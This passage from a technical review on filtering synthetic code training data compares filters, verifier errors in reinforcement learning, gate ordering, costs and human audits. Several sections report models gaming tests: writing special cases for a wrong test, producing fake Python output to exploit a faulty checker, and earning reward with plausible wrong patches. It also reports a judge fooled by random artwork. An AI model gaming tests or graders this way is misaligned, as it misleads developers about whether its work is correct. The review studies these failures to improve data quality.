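| 67 accepted by the strict filter | 13.6% |
| 8 accepted by the strict filter | 11.3% |
| 67 accepted by the lax filter | 8.6% |
| 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |

Of the 67 projects that passed the lax filter, 54 would have failed the strict one, and training on them did not improve the model. Training on eight projects that passed the strict filter improved the model more than training on the 67 did.

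In the first round, all 815 candidates that the strict filter rejected contained a parse error, meaning Godot couldn't read the code. On APPS, filtering for code that parsed had no benefit. The results probably differ because the Godot model usually failed to write valid code, while the APPS model's main problem was wrong answers.

A game can start and still ignore its brief. According to a language model that took no part in the filtering, the number of games that both started and implemented their brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates. If these candidates are comparable with the ones above, the share of working games that matched their brief fell from 57% to 34%. The model improved much faster at making working games, which the filter checked for, than at following the brief, which it didn't check.

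The benchmark's official judge, GPT-5.5, scores several qualities of the running game. In a separate test, a coding agent replaced plain coloured rectangles with free artwork and left the game's code unchanged. The art score rose to 1.8 times its previous value. Better art should raise the score, but randomly chosen pictures raised it as much as pictures selected for the game. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason not to train on the judge's scores. They did not train a model that way, so the experiment does not show how much harm this weakness in the judge would do in training.

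### How far these results apply to real filters

He et al. estimate that most programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. The share may well be lower on introductory problems, but the "clean" sets must still contain some wrong programs. Suppose 80% of the passing programs are correct. Then the precision experiment ran from 80% down to 20%, not from 100% to 25%. The gains would still lie on a straight line, but the experiment would not have measured the value of going from 80% to 100%, the range where stronger checks matter most.

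The held-out problems have the same kind of tests, so learning a mistake that APPS tests tend to miss won't lower the model's measured accuracy. The experiment may therefore underestimate the harm done by wrong programs that pass the tests.

The false accepts also differed from those that occur in practice. The researchers added programs that had failed a test, whereas a real false accept has passed every test. It may be nearly right, like the non-strict candidate in the running example, or it may be a lookup table. Nearly correct programs seem to have some value, since the half-pass set produced about 41% of the strict set's gain. Lookup tables might affect the model's accuracy less than its behavior when it sees tests. The APPS and Godot results can't show whether this happens, because the researchers measured what the models could solve and not how often they gamed tests afterwards.

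### Verified data that lowered accuracy

Correct training data doesn't always improve a model. He et al. had Qwen3-4B write five solutions with reasoning for each problem, and used the HARDTESTS suites to label each solution as passing or failing. They kept the 4,989 problems that had at least one of each. From these problems they made three training sets, each with one solution per problem, then trained a model on each set and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

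| Training set | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Even training on the passing solutions lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.5 points. It raised ten-attempt accuracy by 3.8 points, or four more problems out of 105, so the model became less consistent but could solve a wider range of problems.

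This conflicts less with the APPS results than it appears to. In both studies, training on the filtered set produced a better model than training on unfiltered or failing solutions. The studies differ in whether training improved the starting model. The APPS model had seen only 300 solutions and had plenty of room to improve, while He and colleagues started from a finished reasoning model, which fine-tuning on its own answers could easily make worse. A developer therefore can't tell from a filter comparison whether to run the extra round of training.

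The differences are also small for a test of 105 problems. The model trained on the random set, which contained some correct solutions, scored 1.25 points lower in single attempts than the model trained only on failed solutions. That gap is more likely to be noise than a real benefit of training on wrong code.

### When a looser filter does better

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* seems to contradict the case for strict filters more directly. The study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic programs and a fixed amount of other data. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. With the number of programs held constant, accepting those that passed 60–80% of their tests generally gave better models than requiring 100%. Using two tests instead of one raised average accuracy by 3 points, but using three or four lowered it again.

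Faulty tests are one likely reason. When human programmers wrote new tests for a sample of the data, 49% of the programs that had failed DeepSeek's tests passed the tests written by junior programmers. This suggests that the filter was discarding a lot of good code, although passing a second set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

A lower threshold can help when some tests are wrong. Suppose each test's expected output has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A correct program then passes all ten tests only 35% of the time, but passes at least seven of them 99% of the time. However, a lower threshold also accepts more incorrect programs. If three of the ten tests contain ties that affect the answer, the non-strict program passes the other seven and is accepted.

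This explanation also fits the results for different kinds of tests. On LBPP, a hard benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% reduced the score by half a point when the tests were basic, but raised it by a point when the test writer had seen a candidate solution and aimed at edge cases. Passing 70% of a varied suite is better evidence of a program's quality than passing 70% of a few similar tests. With the threshold unchanged, moving from the basic tests to the edge-case tests raised average accuracy by 3 points.

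The other likely reason is the mix of problems, because each additional test removed more hard problems than easy ones, at least by a language model's difficulty ratings. In a separate comparison, models trained on sets with more hard problems scored 6 points higher on average than models trained on sets with more easy ones, a larger effect than any change in the filter.

Correctness still mattered when the problems stayed the same. One comparison used 41,000 problems that each had a good and a bad solution. The good solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the bad ones passed 5%. The model trained on the good solutions scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the bad ones.

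The two studies agree once we account for the mix of problems. Zhou and colleagues kept that mix fixed in their precision experiment and used tests written by people, so most of the failing programs were probably wrong. A strict filter could then only improve the data. In the other study, a strict filter also discarded correct programs and hard problems. A low threshold made up for some of that loss, but it helped because the tests were faulty, not because wrong code had any value.

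### Reinforcement learning changes the costs

In rejection sampling, a false reject only keeps a correct program out of the training set, but in reinforcement learning it penalises the model for a correct answer. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The model learns to produce more attempts like those that scored above average and fewer like those that scored below. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

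If all eight attempts in a group are correct, a perfect check gives each a reward of 1, and the group has no effect on training. If the check wrongly rejects two of them, the average reward drops to 0.75, and training pushes the model away from those two correct programs. At a 25% false-reject rate, about 90% of all-correct groups contain at least one wrongly rejected program.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with GRPO, giving the tests either a 25% false-reject rate or a 25% false-accept rate. After clean training, 69.6% of the model's attempts passed the uncorrupted tests, compared with 62.9% after training with false accepts and 60.8% with false rejects, so false rejects were no longer harmless. The false-reject models also scored 1.9 points lower than the false-accept models on held-out problems, but the interval runs from −5.1 to +1.0, so the difference could be chance.

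A model can also learn to trigger false accepts if they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built faults into the checker. Rejecting correct answers in one common format slowed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" made accuracy level off too early. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models began to write imitation Python code followed by a made-up result.

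These experiments cover only arithmetic, but test gaming also produces false accepts with a pattern that a model can learn. The overall error rate is a poor guide to this danger. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even when the checker's false-accept rate started very low.

Random errors seem to do less damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of clean training, though the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. With 30% reversed, the average was about 2 points lower than with clean training.

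Reversing a group's results reverses the direction of learning for that group. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so at p = 0.2, 60% of it remains and it still points in the right direction. The errors also change each time a problem comes up, whereas the model trains on a wrong program in a stored training set again on every pass through the data.

When Plesner and colleagues used language models as judges to predict the test results, the judge's quality made a large difference. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. Each judge result comes from one run.

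Better tests helped in reinforcement learning too. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with the tests from TACO and once with their own tests, HARDTESTS. The model trained with TACO's tests solved 37.0% of problems in one attempt and 57.1% in ten, while the model trained with HARDTESTS solved 39.4% and 64.8%. Because HARDTESTS makes fewer errors of both kinds, we can't tell from this comparison which kind mattered more.

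#### Repository tasks

The SWE-Gym audit provides the clearest evidence about false rejects on larger tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on several sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds per set. The original and audited sets matched in difficulty. The figures below are for held-out tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
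| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited for false rejects | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests for false accepts | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Removing or repairing tasks that reject correct fixes raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Replacing the tasks that the base model never solved was not an adequate substitute. Those tasks rarely affected training, because every attempt at them failed and earned the same reward. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups it learned from. In rejection sampling, such tasks would also supply training examples.

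The extra tests caught about a quarter of the false accepts but made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores. This is weak evidence that false accepts are harmless, because the benchmarks' own tests accept wrong patches and so could not have shown whether the model wrote fewer of them. The extra tests also covered only 143 of the 512 tasks, and in two seeds the model trained with these tests passed them 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them.

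In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that strengthening weak tests lowered the model's success on its training tasks but raised it on held-out ones. To find the weak tests, they had an agent write plausible but wrong patches, and such a patch earned full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result comes from single runs on 4,889 tasks, all with tests known to be too loose. The gain could be due to covering so many more tasks with weak tests, but it could also be due to chance.

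### Gaming learned from clean solutions

Even a perfect filter for gamed code may not prevent a model from learning to game tests. An experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tested this as follows:

1. Give the model coding problems along with their tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. A program can pass them all only by treating that test as a special case.
2. Add an instruction to pass the tests even if this requires special cases. The model then wrote special cases in 28% of its answers.
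3. Sample ten answers per problem, choose honest ones and remove any remaining special cases. This left 146 examples.
4. Delete the instruction from the stored prompts, and fine-tune the same model on the examples.

Although every solution it trained on was honest, the trained model wrote special cases for new problems of the same kind more often than the original model did. When the experimenters left the instruction in the stored prompts, training on honest solutions reduced gaming.

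The increase was nearly as large as the one from training on only gamed solutions and keeping the instruction. A commenter objected that this comparison exaggerates the effect. A model trained on gamed code with the instruction present can learn to game tests only when instructed to, so such a model is a weak baseline.

The experimenters also used the data to train other OpenAI models. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often gamed the tests before this training. In all of them, deleting the instruction led to more gaming than keeping it.

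The experimenters think the cause is the reasoning that comes before the code in each example. Half of these passages mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning includes the idea of a workaround for the wrong test, but the code just returns `min(x, y, z)`. Fine-tuning makes the whole passage more likely, including the idea of a workaround. Because the instruction has been removed from the prompt, the model learns to bring up that idea without being asked.

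Another possible explanation is that some gamed solutions escaped the filter. The language model judge missed two or three, which a manual check caught. But the effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

*Subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text shows no visible sign of it, may also have contributed. It is thought to work mainly between models that share the same base model. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the data, but it also appeared in other models, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the only cause.

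Training on the code without the reasoning would help to settle the question. Several commenters suggested this, and the experimenters agreed it would be informative but had not yet tried it. If the reasoning causes the problem, a filter that inspects only the finished program won't be enough, and the developer would have to filter or remove the reasoning as well.

The experiment covers one narrow task with few examples, and the experimenters doubt that this effect explains why today's leading models game tests. The effect matters most to developers who urge a model to pass the tests while it generates candidate solutions, then save the results with a plainer prompt.

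It is also the only fine-tuning experiment described here that removes gamed programs and then counts gaming in the trained model. Each of its training sets was either entirely honest or entirely gamed. A real filter lets through a small share of gamed programs. Measuring the effect of that share would require training on sets of equal size that differ only in their proportion of gamed programs.

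## Combining the checks and paying for them

Every check lets some bad programs through, so developers usually run several and keep only the candidates that pass all of them. The table compares the checks. Costs marked "est." are estimates, and the rest are published figures. The last column lists which of the other five candidates in the running example each check can tell apart from `linear`, the plain correct solution. The guarded program is also correct, so telling it apart from `linear` is a mistake.

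| Check | Needs | Cost per problem | Cost per candidate | Typical false accepts | Typical false rejects | Separates from `linear` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hidden tests | Trusted solutions for the expected outputs | $0.23 | 5 s of processor time | Faults that no test input triggers | Valid answers that the test does not allow | lookup, rise_counter, non_strict, brute_force, given the right inputs |
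| Mutation testing | A correct solution to mutate | 1.6 min of processor time (est.) | Only the time to run added tests | Slow programs, faults unlike any mutant | Programs that differ from the reference where the task allows it | lookup, rise_counter, non_strict, through the tests it adds |
| Properties | Rules that follow from the task, an input generator | $0.04 to $2.24 (est.) | 2.5 s of processor time | Wrong outputs that satisfy every property | Programs that break a false property | lookup, rise_counter, non_strict |
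| Comparison with a reference | A trusted program, an input generator | The price of the reference | Seconds to 3 min (est.) | Faults that the reference shares or the inputs miss | Other right answers | lookup, rise_counter, non_strict, brute_force, given the right inputs |
| Static rules | The program's text | None | 1 ms (est.) | Ordinary bugs, disguised lookup tables | Base cases, legitimate tables, abstract methods | lookup, and guarded by mistake |
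| Review by a language model | The task and the program, or the record of a run | $2.27 if it also reviews the task (est.) | $0.0055 for a short program, $0.024 for an agent's run (est.) | Wrong code with a persuasive explanation | Code that breaks an invented requirement | Any of the four bad ones, but not reliably |

### How much each gate removes in practice

*CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that learns to write code for analysing advertising data. Teacher models produced about 100,000 runs, and three gates filtered them in turn.

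| Reason for removal | Runs received | Runs removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fails or exceeds the time limit | 100,000 | 42,100 | 42% |
| Output is empty or lacks a requested figure | 57,900 | 20,500 | 35% |
| Judges find that the request, plan and code don't match | 37,400 | 22,300 | 60% |

Only 15,100 runs remained after filtering. The judges rejected 60% of the runs that had executed and returned complete output. Either most of this code did something other than what the user asked for, or the judges were often wrong, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Because the mechanical checks came first, the judges read 37,400 runs instead of 100,000.

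In another pipeline, a similar check removed very little. *PrivCode++* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic code under a privacy guarantee, reports that 34.38% of 50,000 samples failed to compile or run. A language model then described each remaining program in words, and comparing these descriptions with the original instructions removed a further 5.91%. Removal counts show how much data is left, but not which of the two pipelines produced cleaner data.

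A later check is most useful if it can find faults that earlier ones can't. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes a pipeline for questions that a model answers by calling public data services. Fixed rules remove duplicates and badly formed examples, and language models remove questions that reveal their answers or can't be graded. The last stage solves each question again independently, because neither earlier stage can detect a wrong stored answer.

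For two kinds of fault, that pipeline removes a question only if two judges agree that it has the fault. This protects good examples but lets more bad ones through. Suppose each judge rejects 10% of good examples and misses 20% of bad ones, independently of the other. If both must reject an example to remove it, the pipeline loses 1% of the good examples and keeps 36% of the bad ones. If one rejection is enough, it loses 19% of the good ones and keeps 4% of the bad ones.

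### Which check to run first

If every gate always gives the same verdict on a program, the order of the gates doesn't change which candidates survive. It only changes how many candidates each gate has to examine. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove which order is cheapest. Let c be a gate's cost per candidate and p the share of candidates it passes. Running gate A before gate B costs c_A + p_A·c_B per candidate, because B examines only what A passed. The reverse order costs c_B + p_B·c_A. Gate A should therefore go first if

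c_A / (1 − p_A) ≤ c_B / (1 − p_B)

Each side is a gate's cost per rejection. Sorting all the gates by this ratio, lowest first, minimises the total cost, because swapping any two adjacent gates that are out of order lowers it. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) gives the same rule and traces it to earlier work.

Running the cheapest check first is a good rule of thumb, but it isn't always right. Suppose one check costs 0.1 cents and rejects 2% of candidates, and another costs 0.5 cents and rejects 40%. Running the cheaper check first costs an average of 0.59 cents per candidate, and running the more expensive one first costs 0.56. Paranjape and colleagues simulated 500 sets of 50 filters. Sorting by cost alone was always somewhat worse than sorting by the ratio of cost to rejection rate, but sorting by rejection rate alone was sometimes far more expensive.

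The proof assumes that the gates reject candidates independently, which is rarely true of code. The developer should therefore measure p on the candidates that would reach the gate, as with f in the first section.

The ratio also counts the rejection of a correct program as a success. To decide whether a gate is worth using, the developer needs to weigh the wrong candidates it removes against its cost and the correct candidates it loses. The broad static rules in *FrogNano* cost almost nothing to run, but as a gate they would remove 515 unconfirmed runs along with 31 gamed ones. If those 515 runs were honest and cost 10 cents each to replace, the gate would cost $1.66 per gamed run removed. Having a judge read all 546 flagged runs at 2.4 cents each would cost 42 cents per gamed run removed and keep the honest ones.

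### The cost of one correct example

Let g be the cost of generating a candidate, k the average cost of checking one, B the cost of preparing checks for a problem and n the number of candidates per problem. Then N candidates cost N·(g + k + B/n). The gates accept s·t·N correct ones, where s is the share of candidates that are correct and t is the share of those that pass every gate. Dividing gives

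cost per correct accepted example = (g + k + B/n) / (s·t)

The denominator also equals yield times precision. In a chain of gates, k is the first gate's cost plus each later gate's cost multiplied by the share of candidates that reach it.

This example uses the 1,000 candidates from the first section, 100 of them correct, and assumes there are eight for each of 125 problems. Generating each candidate costs 1 cent, and running the visible tests on all 1,000 costs about 7 cents. In the table, each option for the second gate leaves the same 95 correct and 18 wrong programs, so the options differ only in cost.

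| Second gate | Total cost | Correct | Wrong | Cost per correct example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.10 | 100 | 90 | $0.10 |
| Judge reads the 190 that pass the visible tests | $11.10 | 95 | 18 | $0.12 |
| Judge reads all 1,000 before the visible tests | $15.50 | 95 | 18 | $0.16 |
| New hidden tests for 44 problems | $20.20 | 95 | 18 | $0.21 |
| New hidden tests for all 125 problems | $38.80 | 95 | 18 | $0.41 |

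The figure of 44 problems assumes that about 35% of problems have a candidate that passes the visible tests, as in the APPS experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Writing hidden tests only for those problems roughly halves the total cost. But if a problem's visible tests are faulty and reject every candidate, that problem never gets better tests. Later training rounds can reuse the hidden tests, so the tests cost less per example over time.

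With long agent runs, rejecting correct candidates can cost more than the check itself. If each run costs $1 to generate and one in ten is correct, each correct run costs about $10. A gate that rejects five correct runs wastes $50, while having a judge read the records of 190 runs costs about $4.60.

A lax gate doesn't reduce the number of candidates needed for each correct example. The Godot model produced about one game that started for every 12 candidates, whichever gate the developer used, and the lax gate only added 814 broken games to the 73 working ones. A better generator does reduce the number. When Zhou and colleagues ran their loop with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of training candidates that passed the strict gate rose from 4.6% to 17.5% over the rounds, which cut the candidates per accepted game from 22 to about 6.

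Developers can also reduce the computation the checks require by running fewer tests on each program. Ahmad and colleagues had 445,618 programs to test and an average of 192.7 generated tests per problem, so using every test would have taken about 86 million runs. They capped the tests at 50 per problem, which reduced the total to at most about 22 million.

### Gates that miss the same programs

After two gates, the example has 95 correct programs and 18 wrong ones, a precision of 84%. Suppose a third gate keeps 95% of correct programs and, like the second, misses 20% of the 90 wrong programs that passed the visible tests. Its value depends on how many of the 18 remaining wrong programs it also misses.

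| Third gate | Correct left | Wrong left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 18 | 84.1% |
| Misses an independent 20% of the 18 | 90.25 | 3.6 | 96.2% |
| Misses 60% of the 18 | 90.25 | 10.8 | 89.3% |
| Misses all 18 | 90.25 | 18 | 83.4% |

In the last row, the developer pays for another check, loses about five correct programs and ends up with a slightly higher share of wrong programs in the data. Yet all three versions of the third gate would look equally good if the developer tested each one by itself on the 90 wrong programs.

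Overlap between gates is an advantage when they reject correct programs. If the second gate has already removed every correct program that the third would reject, the third loses no more correct code. Ideally, then, the two gates wrongly reject the same correct programs and wrongly accept different incorrect ones.

The developer can't measure this overlap with a chain that stops at the first rejection. They have to run every gate on a random sample of candidate programs and have people label those programs.

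Checks tend to fail together when they depend on the same source. Tests whose expected outputs come from a reference solution, mutants of that reference, and direct comparison with it all inherit its mistakes. If the reference counts ties as rises, all three favour the non-strict program over the correct ones. Two sets of inputs from one generator will both miss mistakes in handling ties if the generator never produces a tie.

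A model that writes both the solution and its tests creates the same problem. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), a model writes three solution-and-test pairs for each task, and the pipeline keeps the first solution that passes its own tests. The extra attempts keep good tasks that one bad draft would otherwise eliminate. But if the model misreads "strictly" in both the solution and the tests, the wrong solution still passes.

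A judge from the same model family as the generator carries a similar risk, because it may make the same misreading or accept the same excuse. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* uses open models to write the training data and proprietary models only to verify it.

Checks are less likely to fail together when they use different evidence, such as a timed run on a long input, a judge's reading of the code, and the record of an agent's run. A subtle problem can still make several checks fail at once, so developers should separately measure how often checks fail together on hard problems.

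### The shift towards easy problems

Strict checks change which problems remain in the training set. If a developer samples eight candidates per problem, the chance that at least one correct candidate passes them is 1 − (1 − s·t)⁸, where s·t is the chance that a single candidate is correct and passes.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Gates keep all correct code | Gates keep half of it |
|---|---|---|
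| 50% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 57% | 34% |
| 2% | 15% | 8% |

Halving recall loses about a tenth of the easy problems but nearly half of the hard ones.

This shift probably explains much of Ahmad and colleagues' surprising result. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for CodeContests problems.

| Training data | Programs | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
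|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The passing and failing sets are each a third the size of the full set. Size could therefore explain why the passing set did worse than the full set, but not why it did worse than the failing set. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing programs came from harder problems. The examples also contained DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which may be useful even when the final program is wrong.

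Faulty tests may have contributed too. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* cites a finding from *CodeContests+* that the original tests for more than 4,000 problems reject nearly all correct submissions. Some of the "failing" programs may therefore have been correct.

Filtering whole problems can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* started with 12,275 contest problems and ended with 2,723 that had reliable tests. The largest cut removed 4,762 problems that didn't have at least one correct and one wrong Python solution to check new tests against. Later filters required at least five correct solutions per problem and set limits of 5% on false accepts and 25% on correct solutions lost. The paper warns that aggressive filtering could leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate. The five-solution minimum probably also favors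 easy problems, since people solve hard ones less often.

A developer can select hard examples to counter the shift. *ExecVerify* (2026) trains models to predict what a program will output. Running the programs removed about 18% of 479,000 examples. The pipeline then kept only those that a 7-billion-parameter model predicted correctly in at most three of ten attempts, which left 119,358. Selecting hard examples is fairly safe here because running the program supplies the right answer. *The Verification Horizon* found that when tests are unreliable, selecting tasks that models rarely solve also selects for bad tests.

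Another way is to draw more candidates for hard problems, as Ahmad and colleagues did for about 4,500 hard questions. Those candidates need stricter checking because fewer of them are correct. To reach 90% precision when half the candidates are correct, the gates must multiply the odds that a candidate is correct by 9. When only 2% are correct, they must multiply the odds by 441. The two gates in the running example multiply the odds by 47.5, which gives a precision of only 49% when 2% are correct. Adding a third gate with the same error rates as the second raises precision to 82%, if its misses are independent of the other gates' misses. It therefore makes sense to use the expensive checks on hard problems and to count the accepted problems at each difficulty level after every gate.

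### Auditing with a small human-checked sample

People have to inspect some candidates, because the gates' results don't show how often the gates are wrong. A target of "1% false accepts" can mean that at most 1% of accepted programs are wrong, or that the gates accept at most 1% of wrong programs.

To check that at most 1% of accepted programs are wrong, the developer draws a random sample of them. If 1% were wrong, a sample of n would contain no wrong programs with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so if all 299 sampled programs are correct, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the share of wrong ones is below 1%. Allowing one wrong program requires a sample of 473, and allowing two requires 628. The developer must choose the sample size and the number of wrong programs allowed in advance, because extending the sample whenever a wrong program turns up weakens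 the guarantee.

Good pipelines can fail this audit. If 0.5% of accepted programs are wrong, a sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no wrong programs. A much smaller sample can expose a bad pipeline. In the example, 18 of the 113 accepted programs are wrong, so a sample of 20 has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

To check that a gate accepts at most 1% of wrong programs, the developer needs 299 wrong candidates that reach the gate, and the gate must reject them all. In the example, 47% of the candidates that pass the visible tests are wrong, so people would have to label about 630 to find 299 wrong ones. At ten minutes each, that takes 105 hours, compared with 50 hours to label 299 accepted programs. The developer can then reuse the labels to test every later gate and to measure how often the gates accept the same wrong programs.

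Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they miss a fifth of the wrong programs, the sample has to grow from 299 to 373. Reviewers should work without seeing the gates' results, and the sample should include only one program per problem because candidates for the same problem often share a fault.

A single sample from the whole training set gives only a loose bound on the error rate for hard problems. If 3% of the accepted programs are for hard problems, a sample of 299 will contain about nine of them. Even if all nine are correct, up to 28% of the accepted programs for hard problems could be wrong, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% requires a separate sample of 299 programs for hard problems, all of them correct.

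The developer should also have people inspect some rejected programs, since a sample of accepted ones contains no false rejects. In the example, the second gate rejects 77 programs, five of them correct, so a sample of 50 rejects would include about three of those five.
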